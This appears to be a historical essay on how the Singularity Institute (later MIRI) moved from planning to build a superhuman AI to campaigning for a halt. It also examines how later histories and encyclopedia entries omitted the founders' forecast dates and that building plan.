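| From 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, raising awareness and advice | Last of four activities, "as necessary" |

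The statement for 2000 already included the word "Friendly", and the statement for 2007 still put developing an AI first. Yudkowsky was working on safety by 2001 and had rejected his old designs by 2003. After 2005, the institute still wanted to build an AI and, from 2008, paid for work on one. An older version of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the usual summary, that the institute was founded to accelerate AI but had focused since 2005 on managing the risks. This is wrong about the years both before and after 2005.

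The institute's public writing changed before its stated purpose did, so someone who followed only that writing could reasonably think the institute changed direction in 2005. That year it moved to California and gave talks on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

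In 2010, the institute's aim changed so that building an AI was, for the first time, no longer clearly its purpose. The institute also stopped giving a date. In 2001, it had expected an AI to surpass humans probably around 2008 or 2010, but in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), it wrote that it did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur. It still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and did not expect faster hardware to solve it. By 2011, the Singularity Institute's strategic plan described it as a leader since 2000 in "studying the impact" of advanced AI, although Yudkowsky still hoped to assemble a team to build an AI.

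From 2013, one of MIRI's four stated activities was to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". It used the same clause in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024. In both 2013 and 2024, the list also includes a promise to advise "researchers, leasers and laypeople", where "leasers" is presumably a slip for "leaders". Nobody corrected that word in eleven years, so the clause about building an AI may also have survived because nobody revised the list. The institute never removed the aim, but that is weak evidence that anyone there still had it.

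### OpenCog

After 2002, the institute came closest to developing an AI through OpenCog, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who became the institute's director of research in 2007. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* dates the institute's funding for the project to January 2008. Goertzel's company Novamente contributed a large body of code and designs from the previous seven years. Google funded eleven students to work on OpenCog in the summer of 2008.

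OpenCog was meant to let programmers combine different AI programs in one system. The project promised to welcome "a liberal variety of new and replacement components and cognitive architectures", according to a copy of its introductory page on the blog *GoodnessGenomics & Cell Recycling* (2008). Anyone could use the results, including people with no interest in Friendliness. OpenCog was hard to reconcile with the institute's decision against open source in 2000 or with Yudkowsky's conclusion in 2002 that nobody should build a mind before knowing it was safe.

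Goertzel also disagreed with the institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI, according to his Alignment Forum profile. In October 2010 he published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proven Friendly design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI was risky, but thought nobody at the institute had argued rigorously for this conclusion. He expected to learn more about safety by experimenting with early, limited AGIs than by working out a theory first.

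His first point was a reasonable demand. His second depends on whether a weak system's behaviour is a good guide to how it will behave when it is strong, which is still one of the main disagreements in AI safety.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow and Emerson ran the organisation, so Yudkowsky's change of mind was not a change of policy for the whole institute. Goertzel's work for the institute was limited to OpenCog. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave the project less attention, and Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010. For the 2010 tax year, the institute changed its stated purpose to the "theory and particulars" of safe AI. The timing suggests that the new wording reflected a real change in the institute's work, but neither event proves why the other happened.

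### Karnofsky's criticism

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought the institute was trying to build a Friendly AI, or to develop a theory others could use to build one, and he criticised both aims.

Karnofsky argued that an AI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous even if its designers believed they had proved it safe. They would not have been able to test the theory on anything similar, and a small error could be fatal. Yudkowsky had drawn a very similar lesson in 2002, but Karnofsky applied it to the institute's own remedy. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the designers have correctly described the world or what people value.

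Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine. An agent, in his terms, calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and other good options. Google Maps, for example, works out a route but doesn't drive the car. If people could build very capable tools, they might never need to work out how to give an AI the right goals.

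Yudkowsky replied that June. He argued that a person can check a route at a glance but could not check a superhuman plan with millions of consequences. The machine would have to choose which consequences to mention, and to choose well it would need to know what people care about, so the difficulty of specifying human values would arise again when the machine explained its plan. This is a good answer for plans that nobody can understand, but weaker for less ambitious uses, where people could check the results and still gain a great deal. Yudkowsky also said that one proposal among many did not show the institute had neglected its job, and that the world needed full-time specialists to examine such proposals.

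Karnofsky also complained that the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements from experts, and that it seemed to have avoided tasks where failure would be visible. He said its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular books, which had only a distant connection to building an AI or developing a theory of one. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, answered in July and accepted many of the organisational criticisms. He mentioned that two former employees had stolen $118,000 and that the institute had won judgments against both. Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's post the second attempt at "informed criticism" of the institute, the first being his own debate with Hanson.

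By then Karnofsky had been discussing the institute with its staff and donors for more than a year, and neither side had changed its position on the main question. He later conceded that AI risk mattered more than he had thought, but he did not accept the institute's solution. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

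### From a machine to a theory

The institute sold its conference in December 2012, and Muehlhauser announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Both steps fit Karnofsky's complaint about unrelated activities, which may have hastened the change without causing it. Muehlhauser had been reorganising the institute since before the criticism appeared, and it had already held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012.

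One of the main problems came from the idea of a seed AI. Suppose an AI reasons from a set of axioms and will switch on a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will be good. If the successor uses the same axioms, the AI must also prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that this is impossible for systems of this kind. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

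An AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each new version could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 and found only partial ways around it. The institute had stopped trying to write a self-improving program by then, but it was still studying how such a program could trust its own improvements.

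By 2016, MIRI was mainly a research group. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists about $1.15 million in spending on research and $106,000 on outreach. MIRI considered logical induction its best result. This is a method by which a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In July 2016, MIRI announced a programme of research on machine-learning systems, which are closer to the AI that companies were developing. It put most of that programme aside a year later because two of the researchers had left and another was on leave.

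MIRI then came closer to building AI again. In November 2018, Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, described a search for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the way companies trained neural networks. MIRI hired programmers for this work and kept most of the results secret by default, so outsiders can't judge how close it was to a design. In December 2020, MIRI reported that progress had been slow and that it needed to change course.

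As late as 2024, MIRI stated in *Transparency and Financials* that people needed "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs", although by then it had largely stopped expecting to produce one in time.

### From a theory to a halt

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop all large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In May 2024, MIRI adopted the aim of persuading the major powers to halt development of the most capable AI systems. The researchers who had continued its work on the theory of agents left the following month.

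This reversed its 2010 position. The Singularity Institute argued then that a restrictive global treaty would be very difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The institute therefore made developing Friendly AI its main approach. By 2024, its work consisted of technical research on how governments could regulate AI and verify international agreements, and of explaining the danger to the public and policymakers.

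In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that even a careful group with good intentions would fail if it used anything like present methods, so the warning covers a project like the one the founders began in 2000. In November, MIRI's researchers published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in limiting AI training and tracking AI chips.

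They called it an agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. MIRI would like people to build superintelligence one day if they learn how to do so safely, so the old clause about implementing one "as necessary" is technically consistent with its campaign. But MIRI no longer presents itself as the group that should build it, and it wants the rest of the world to wait as well.

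### Correction or retreat

A sympathetic reader could see these changes as people following an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, while a less sympathetic one could see an organisation that failed to build what it had promised and kept finding new reasons to exist. The order of events helps to decide between these readings.

Yudkowsky's change of mind about danger looks like an honest correction. He had published *Creating Friendly AI* before the institute cancelled Flare, and he rejected his old proposals only about two years after the institute's founding, when failure had not yet forced him to. The correction also made his task much harder, since he now had to solve a problem he had once expected the machine to solve. He had little need to use that difficulty as an excuse for slow progress, because he was only about two years into the ten he had set himself.

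The institute's lack of success better explains why it gave up building. The same correction can't explain it, because the institute kept looking for programmers for years afterwards. Building became less prominent in the statement of purpose in 2007, 2010 and again in 2013, and during those years the institute had neither a design nor a team. Meanwhile, companies with far more money entered the field, DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, so a small charity could no longer expect to build AI first, whatever it thought about safety.

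The retreat was not necessarily dishonest. It's reasonable to abandon a project that isn't working, and MIRI has not hidden its original purpose, since its tax returns back to 2000 are still available on its website. But it would be misleading to attribute the whole change to a discovery about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's writing at the time suggests that the institute would have started work in 2005 if it had found its programmers and a design it trusted.

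Growing fear of AI did not at first reduce the desire to build it, because the original argument was that the project was worth starting whenever its own AI was less dangerous than the threat it was racing. In 2000, that threat was nanotechnology. After 2002, Yudkowsky could substitute an AI built by somebody more careless and reach the same conclusion, as long as he thought his own AI would be safer. This is what he meant in 2008 by new justifications for the same plan, although he was describing himself as he was in 2001.

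Two changes eventually undermined the plan: the institute's chance of finishing first fell, and the danger it saw in its own AI rose. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a careless AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone, that the institute's AI would have a 90% chance, and that the institute has a 1% chance of finishing first. Building then adds 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.90), or 0.05 percentage points, to humanity's chance of survival. A campaign with a 1% chance of bringing about a permanent halt adds 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points, nineteen times as much. The institute could therefore still think a treaty unlikely, as it did in 2010, and yet come to prefer it.

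## What published histories keep and leave out, 2005 to 2026

Most people who want to know how the institute began will read an encyclopedia entry, the institute's own website or a few paragraphs in a newspaper, rather than its tax returns or the archive of a mailing list. The table below shows which of ten accounts mention the dates when the founders expected the singularity, the institute's plan to build a superhuman AI itself, the plan for programmers to write it by hand, and the race against nanotechnology.

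Three of the accounts are versions of Wikipedia's article on the institute. Three more come from the institute or its leaders: the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), MIRI's current history page, and the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The other four are Fox's post *The Singularity Wars*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2016 grant, the Timelines chronology, and the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* in a wiki for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

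| Account | Founders' dates | Plan to build the AI | Programming by hand | Nanotechnology race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2005 | Only "the next few decades" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singularity Institute, 2011 | No | No | No | No |
| *The Singularity Wars*, 2013 | No | No | No | No |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | No | No | No | No |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | No | Only "accelerate" | No | No |
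| Timelines, about 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effective altruism wiki, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| MIRI, 2025 | No | Only "accelerating" | No | No |

None of the ten accounts gives a year or range of years in which the founders expected the singularity, and none mentions the race against nanotechnology. Seven leave out the programming. The plan to build an AI appears most often, in four accounts. Two more say that the institute wanted to accelerate AI, which is a weaker claim because an organisation can accelerate AI by paying or advising others to build it.

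These ten histories are easy to find and can be dated at least roughly. They give a fair idea of what a curious newcomer will read, but they aren't a random sample, so they don't show how many histories have the same gaps. They also aren't independent, since six come from Wikipedia or from the institute and its leaders. The sample includes no full-length histories. It leaves out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and journalists' books about AI companies, which had far more room for this kind of detail. The effective altruism wiki covers the institute's history in two sentences, one on the founding and one on the change of name, so its four blanks mean very little.

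Timelines, the most thorough account, lists the first AI documents, the Flare language, the search for programmers and the exact wording of each statement of purpose. It also gives the day Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, but even this account omits the year by which he hoped to finish.

### Wikipedia from 2005 to 2024

Wikipedia's article on the institute began on 14 April 2004, according to Timelines. By November 2005, when a blog copied it under the title *Yudkowsky*, it had more about the plan to build AI than the 2011 and 2018 versions did. The institute was "tentatively planning to use C++ or Java", two ordinary programming languages, once full-scale work on the AI began. In June 2004 it had released "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer", a sort of job description for prospective team members.

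But this version already left out the dates. It said the founders believed that people could create a seed AI "within the next few decades", which, counted from 2000, could easily mean 2030 or 2040. The institute's range in 2001 had ended in 2020. The vaguer wording can't have been meant to hide a failed forecast, because in November 2005 the forecast's most likely years, 2008 and 2010, were still in the future.

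The 2005 article is also misleading about what people feared. Under the heading "Early Years", it says the main donors saw rogue AI as a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. That may have been true of the donors by then, but the plan of 2000 was to build AI to save people from nanotechnology.

The 2005 and 2011 versions of the Wikipedia article give different reasons for the end of Flare. The 2005 version says the institute's analysts had concluded that inventing a new language for AI "reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". The 2011 version attributes Flare's end to a greater focus on Friendly AI, which turns a technical mistake into a decision in favour of safety. The older explanation is easier to believe because it is unflattering and appears in an article that is otherwise very friendly to the institute, calling one of its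 conference appearances "yet another strong showing".

The 2011 version still said that the institute was founded "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and explained that Flare was for seed AI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy made in or after August 2018, no longer mentioned Flare or seed AI. Its first sentence gave the institute's purpose as "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence". The article's sources for this were the *Financial Times*, the *New Yorker* and an interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. So by 2015 anyone who followed the press could have known about the original enthusiasm for AI.

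The 2018 copy also says that MIRI's researchers were sceptical of singularity advocates "like Ray Kurzweil" who thought superintelligence was "just around the corner". That is a fair description of MIRI in 2015, when the cited article was published. But in 2001 the institute had expected an AI to surpass humans by 2020, while Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029. The copy leaves out the institute's forecast, so a reader will think the institute had always been more cautious than Kurzweil.

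By February 2024 the article's opening had lost the original aim as well. In an offline copy of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first sentence describes an institute "focused since 2005" on identifying and managing the risks of AI. In 2018, the opening had contrasted this focus with the earlier aim of accelerating AI. Without that contrast, the sentence leaves out what the institute did in its first five years. Editors kept the original aim in the article's history section. But in April 2024 Google's information panel for *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* showed only part of the opening sentence, the founder's name, the year 2000 and a purpose that mentioned only safety research.

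A sentence like that one may have led to an error on a University of Texas website. In a discussion of the 2025 book, Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* says that Yudkowsky and Soares founded MIRI together in 2005. The institute was already five years old by then, and Soares did not become its director until 2015. The page also calls Yudkowsky "a major AI naysayer for 20 years". A reader will think that the two men now best known for warning people about AI founded the institute for that purpose.

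### The institute's accounts of itself

In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute told its history in two sentences and a list of achievements. The sentences name the three founders and describe the institute as a leading organisation for research on the risks of AI. The list of publications goes back to *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 but leaves out *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which in 2005 was still the most detailed public account of how the institute thought a mind worked. This omission may be innocent, since the heading limits the list to AI risks and Friendly AI. The absence of OpenCog, the AI project the institute had funded only three years earlier, is harder to explain, because the list also includes a conference and a website.

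Open Philanthropy wrote on a 2016 web page that MIRI had spent several years mainly "articulating and communicating problems of AI safety". That reasonably describes the Singularity Summit years but not its first few years. Simple ignorance can't explain the mistake, because Karnofsky, who in 2012 had criticised the plan to build a Friendly AI, was one of the three people whose judgments appear on the page, and MIRI's staff reviewed the page before it went up.

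Open Philanthropy doubted the value of MIRI's research but made a grant anyway, partly because MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right values "as early as 2001". That is true, and Open Philanthropy's page adds that others had discussed the dangers of AI before. But it doesn't mention that MIRI was also hoping to finish its own AI by about 2010.

MIRI is now much franker than it was in 2011. Its history page states that the founders' goal in 2000 was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. The page dates MIRI's change of direction to the same three years. This oversimplifies the history, since building an AI remained MIRI's entire stated purpose until 2006.

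This page first mentions timing in its entry for 2017, when MIRI's leaders "became more concerned" that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. It leaves out that in 2001 the institute thought AI would probably surpass humans within a decade, and that by 2010 it said it didn't know when this would happen. Anyone who reads only this page will think the institute started with no particular date in mind and grew worried as the evidence came in. The later concern may have been well founded, but it looks different to someone who knows that the institute had been more confident sixteen years earlier and had been wrong.

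In the introduction to their book arguing against building superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Yudkowsky began in 2000 by trying to build one. They describe MIRI as the first organised group to argue that someone should start work early on making superintelligence safe, then add, "We did not start out saying that." They write that Yudkowsky realised in 2001 that a superintelligence would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard.

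The rest of their summary is less accurate. They write that for its first two decades MIRI "mostly held workshops for interested scientists" and housed a few researchers. But Timelines dates MIRI's first research workshop to November 2012, more than twelve years after the institute was founded. Before then, the institute had started a programming language, advertised for programmers, funded OpenCog, run a large annual conference and set up LessWrong. The introduction makes the attempt to build an AI look like a short episode in Yudkowsky's youth, after which the institute turned to research.

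The introduction also has a long passage on prediction that separates easy calls from hard ones. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. It treats the outcome of building superintelligence with present methods as an easy call and the date as a hard one. It adds that people may expect a technology in two years when it is fifty years away, or the reverse.

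Both of their concrete examples are of people who expected a technology too late. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for a thousand years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The second example is from 2015, when they believe most computer scientists would have said that conversation at ChatGPT's level was thirty or fifty years away. Yudkowsky had made the opposite mistake in his own forecast, by expecting a technology too early, and including it would have supported their claim that dates are hard to predict. It would also have raised the questions of why he was so sure of a hard call in 2001 and whether he can now tell hard calls from easy ones.

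### What insiders remember

Readers of LessWrong in 2013 already knew about the building plan, so they wouldn't notice when an account left it out. In *The Singularity Wars*, Fox wrote that MIRI was not "rushing to develop machine intelligence ASAP" but did not mention that it had once wanted to. One commenter remarked that MIRI was "still far from having a coding team", as if everyone knew that it would need one eventually.

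That knowledge had faded by late 2025, when a longstanding critic of the plan published *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* on the same site. The writer had argued since 2004 that the institute should put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the singularity. The post's main argument was that people could have seen the plan was bad before learning how hard the technical problem was. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw in its AI, and most of the world would not have trusted it with so much power.

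But the writer had to show that the plan had existed before discussing whether it was wise. One reader, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the strategy as making technical progress, building a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. Another user had found a passage saying that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something like it, creating Friendly AI. The writer found it interesting that people now had to search for proof of something every LessWrong reader had known twelve years earlier. Other readers cited a video online since 2011, a mailing-list message from July 2001 and *Creating Friendly AI*.

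After rereading some of the old discussions, the sceptical reader was partly persuaded and accepted that there had been a real strategic debate about whether to build an AI. But the two sides were partly talking about different periods, and the sceptic's memories may be quite accurate for the later one. Neither side was trying to hide anything. The post is good evidence that people close to MIRI can forget the plan within about twelve years, even though the documents are still online.

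Newspapers and magazines tend to describe Yudkowsky's opinions rather than his projects. The *New Statesman* (2025) divides his thinking into three stages: he was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence when he was young, later admitted that a malign AI was possible but thought people could align it with human values, and now believes they can't. This short summary is good and doesn't make him look as if he was always right, but it doesn't distinguish being ecstatic about superhuman intelligence from trying to create it. *DoomsdAI*, a profile in the Indian newspaper DT Next, gives the more usual description of him as "among the first to warn" about powerful AI.

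### How obituaries treated Vinge's forecast

Vinge died on 20 March 2024, just over thirty years after he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". The Popular Science obituary *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* said his visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year", citing recent progress in AI as evidence.

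This was generous, since nobody had yet created a superhuman intelligence. The same article noted that many critics thought even a true artificial general intelligence was out of reach. In the body of his paper, Vinge gave limits of 2005 and 2030 for the creation of a superhuman intelligence. Popular Science left out those limits and quoted a vaguer phrase that promised only the means. From that phrase alone, a defender could argue that the means might have existed by 2024 without anyone knowing.

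The *Guardian* obituary that Pam (2024) copied in *Vernor Vinge obituary* used the same quotation but did not claim that it had come true. The phrase is short and dramatic, and in the next sentence of his abstract Vinge predicts the end of the human era. His range of dates is less dramatic but fairer to him. The range had not yet ended in 2024, so he had been proved neither right nor wrong.

Other people who wrote about Vinge's death kept the range. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Max More, who had taken part in the 1998 debate on the singularity, quoted a 1997 interview in which Vinge said he would be surprised if it came "before 2004 or after 2030". Vinge added that he didn't regard the event as certain and thought it "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". He also doubted that a crash government programme would help, because there had been spectacular cases of people spending large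 sums to force a technology forward with poor results. Two years after the interview, Yudkowsky was planning to bring AI forward by ten years with a small fraction of the money such a programme would spend.

In the LessWrong discussion *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term Technological Singularity* (March 2024), one commenter updated Vinge's range, saying they would be surprised if the event was publicly known to have happened before June 2024 or after about 2029. The commenter also remembered Vinge's dates slipping a little between 1993 and 2005. This is probably wrong, because Vinge said in 1997 that his estimate had not changed, and in 2010 he gave the same two years as in 1993.

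The comment also slightly misremembers a forecast for Friday, 13 November 2026. It says the forecast was that the world's economic output would become infinite that day, but the model behind it, published in 1960, was of the world's population, as Thorstad (2022) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Vinge's range is the only forecast from the 1990s that these tributes mention. Neither the 2021 date from Yudkowsky's early essay nor the institute's forecast for 2008 or 2010 appears in them, though there was no particular reason to include either. Readers in 2024 were therefore reminded of a forecast that might still turn out to be right, but not of the ones that had failed.

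### A critic's list of failures

*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed AI forecasts, gives the institute's forecast of 2001 and explains that Yudkowsky still expected his own team to build the first AI. None of the ten accounts in the table includes both the dates and the plan.

But the entry makes the forecast look more precise than it was. It lists the predicted arrival as 2010, nine years after the prediction, even though the quotation directly below gives a range of 2005 to 2020, which ends nineteen years after the prediction. The entry's explanation is fairer. It notes that nothing of the kind had happened by 2010 "or by 2020", so the forecast failed even over its full range.

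The quotation is also doubtful. In the entry, Yudkowsky guesses that a seed AI will be "going critical" in those years. The entry cites Garfinkel's 2022 post, but in the sentence Garfinkel quotes, the AI is to "reach transhumanity". The years are identical and the meaning is close, so somebody probably put a paraphrase inside quotation marks. Garfinkel's wording is safer for anyone who wants to use the forecast against Yudkowsky.

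Some critics either don't know about the failed dates or don't think them worth using. Thorstad argues that advocates of the singularity make implausible assumptions about how fast a machine's intelligence could grow. He introduces the institute only as a place that studied the idea. His example of a trend extended too far is the 1960 population model, although the institute's own range of dates for the singularity had ended two years before he wrote. The omission is fair because his argument is about rates of growth rather than anyone's record as a forecaster, but it spares the institute an embarrassing example in a paper meant to refute one of its central ideas.

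## Why the early expectations drop out of memory

The people who wrote these histories have not explained why they left out the dates the founders forecast, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. It should still explain why later writers kept the founders' warnings about AI, which come from the same years as the forecasts and often from the same web pages. A cause that would have made people forget both equally can explain why they know little about the institute's early years, but not why they remember the warnings, which are more flattering.

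### Work marked obsolete

On his personal website, Yudkowsky calls "everything dated 2002 or earlier" among his writings "completely obsolete". That covers his calculation that the singularity would come in 2021, the plan with its 2010 target and the institute's 2001 forecast. *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a reading list on LessWrong, calls everything he wrote on AI before 2006 obsolete because the field moves quickly.

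Visitors who accept this have little reason to look for *The Plan to Singularity*, and they won't find it in the website's list of older essays, which has only *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". But Yudkowsky kept some work he had outgrown. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, January 2002), he asked whether people who lived forever would run out of fun. The essay is still on his site, under a note that a later series has replaced it.

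Yudkowsky's advice to treat his oldest writing as a different person's work misled at least one reader. In the comments under the reading list, someone asked why it left out a piece he had written at about 14. Another reader replied that the piece was by someone else with the same name. The first reader withdrew the question but then posted evidence that Yudkowsky had written it, and the second admitted to having taken his advice too literally.

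Some people knew about the old forecasts but didn't mention them. Garfinkel noticed a gap between Yudkowsky's reputation and his record, and made some notes on it, well before publishing *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He decided to write publicly only after Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", in which he took Yudkowsky to be saying that everyone was virtually certain to die soon.

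A defender of Yudkowsky replied that this was like criticising someone's school essays. The defender wrote that Yudkowsky had disowned those views dozens of times and that the articles were "no longer prominently linked anywhere". The defender fairly took the lack of prominent links as evidence that Yudkowsky no longer stood by the articles, but it also means that new readers are unlikely to come across them.

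A critic in the same discussion could not find any post in which Yudkowsky acknowledged his early dates and said what he had learned from them. The defender pointed to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the imaginary conversation from 2021, in which Yudkowsky mentions "a certain teenaged futurist" who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI's breakthrough was 2020, with a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky doesn't say outright that he was the teenager. He explains that he dislikes people who make a mistake when young and then argue that nobody else could do better. The defender conceded that the reference was obscure and needed a lot of context.

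Yudkowsky has acknowledged a failed date, but in a place where few newcomers will find it. His general notices are much easier to find, but they don't list the failed forecasts, so a reader can accept that the old work is obsolete without learning that it predicted a singularity by 2020.

However, the disavowal can't explain why only some early works were left out. *Creating Friendly AI* and the forecast both came out in 2001, so they are equally obsolete by his rule, yet the institute's 2011 strategic plan listed *Creating Friendly AI* and left out the forecast.

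### New names and addresses

The institute changed its web address twice in about eight months, and changed its name in between. Many of the dates in Timelines were worked out from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | Earliest archived copy of the institute's site, at singinst.org |
| June 2012 | singinst.org starts sending visitors to singularity.org |
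| December 2012 | Singularity University announces that it has bought the Singularity Summit |
| January 2013 | The institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| February 2013 | Its new site opens at intelligence.org |
| March to July 2013 | singularity.org sends visitors to intelligence.org |
| By August 2013 | Singularity University runs singularity.org |

Singularity University is a separate organisation that Ray Kurzweil helped found. Links made to the institute at singularity.org in late 2012 therefore led to someone else's website within a year. Fox, who published a guide to the "Singularity" organisations in 2013, welcomed the sale of the conference because he thought it had always been "off-topic" for the institute.

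These changes made the early documents harder to find. Readers of the LessWrong list complained that many of its links to Yudkowsky's early work were dead, even through the web archive. One reader supplied a working link to a copy of "General Intelligence and Seed AI" that the archive had saved from singinst.org in June 2002. Another was puzzled that "Staring into the Singularity", an essay from 1996, mentioned an institute founded in 2000. The oldest version anyone in the discussion could find was from after the founding, when Yudkowsky had added links to the institute's new site. So even someone who finds the early documents may not be able to tell when he made a particular forecast.

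The new name may also have changed how people picture the past. A writer who says that "MIRI" began in 2000 is using a name that most readers associate with warnings about AI. The original name, "the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence", is more likely to make them ask why the institute was interested in a singularity. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The name change came too late to have started the omission. Wikipedia's article already lacked the founders' forecast dates in 2005, and so did the institute's strategic plan in 2011. Dead links would also have made the early warnings as hard to find as the forecasts, since the institute had published both on the same site.

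### People who arrived later

Many of the institute's later supporters first learned of it through sources that did not exist in 2001. According to Timelines, in 2009 the institute called the website LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had discovered it there. Several of its larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010. By the end of 2010, the institute had stopped giving a date for the singularity.

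The newcomers also expected the singularity much later. When LessWrong readers guessed its date in 2009, the median was 2067, and in a later survey it was 2080. To someone who thought the singularity was more than half a century away, a founder's date of 2008 would have sounded like a mistake in the record.

In an online discussion of failed predictions, a reader doubted a claim that Yudkowsky had predicted the singularity for 2005. Other readers found two relevant passages. In one, Yudkowsky recalled that "a few years back" he would have said 2005 to 2020. In the other, from a 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity", he wrote that he had a target date, not a projection. He wanted the singularity to occur in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The institute hoped to finish "in 2008 or so".

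The sceptical reader was partly right, since Yudkowsky hoped for 2005 and gave it as the early end of a range, not as the most likely year. But without the search, the reader might have dismissed the whole story.

Newcomers learn little about the early expectations from short introductions. LessWrong's entry on Yudkowsky opens by saying that he co-founded the institute in 2001 (the correct year is 2000) and that he is mainly concerned with developing a Friendly AI. People who were on the Extropians list remember more. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, an article about a recent debate between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the list, calls him a former "evangelist" for superintelligence who changed his mind "very radically". Even this describes him only as preaching about superintelligence and leaves out his plan to build it.

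Turnover explains how an omission spreads from one summary to the next, but not why the first summary left the dates out. Whoever left them out of the 2005 Wikipedia article seems to have known too much about the building plan to be a newcomer relying on a slogan.

### Advice on introductory writing

In the plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky advised supporters to hold some things back from beginners, which might look like a motive for all the later omissions. He thought that sudden exposure to all of the group's ideas would "send some readers screaming into the night", so he proposed introducing them in three steps. Articles and interviews would reach people who had never heard of the singularity. Interested readers could then move on to bolder web pages, and from there to the technical documents.

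He measured audiences by "future shock level", how advanced a technology they were already comfortable with, and advised against jumping more than two levels at once. A first article for a fairly cautious audience could mention nanotechnology and AI but not godlike machines. It could say that nobody can predict what a more intelligent mind will do, but not that such a mind would then make itself even more intelligent.

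Yudkowsky also insisted that "one mustn't lie to the reader". The introduction could describe change on a smaller scale, but its risks, hopes and moral argument had to be the same as in the full story. He expected superhuman AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. His rule allowed him to write vaguely that greater minds would help humanity, but not to describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because readers of the later documents would realise that he had never believed it. He thought it reasonable to let people become enthusiastic before they read about the dangers, but unethical to use their enthusiasm to persuade them that there were none.

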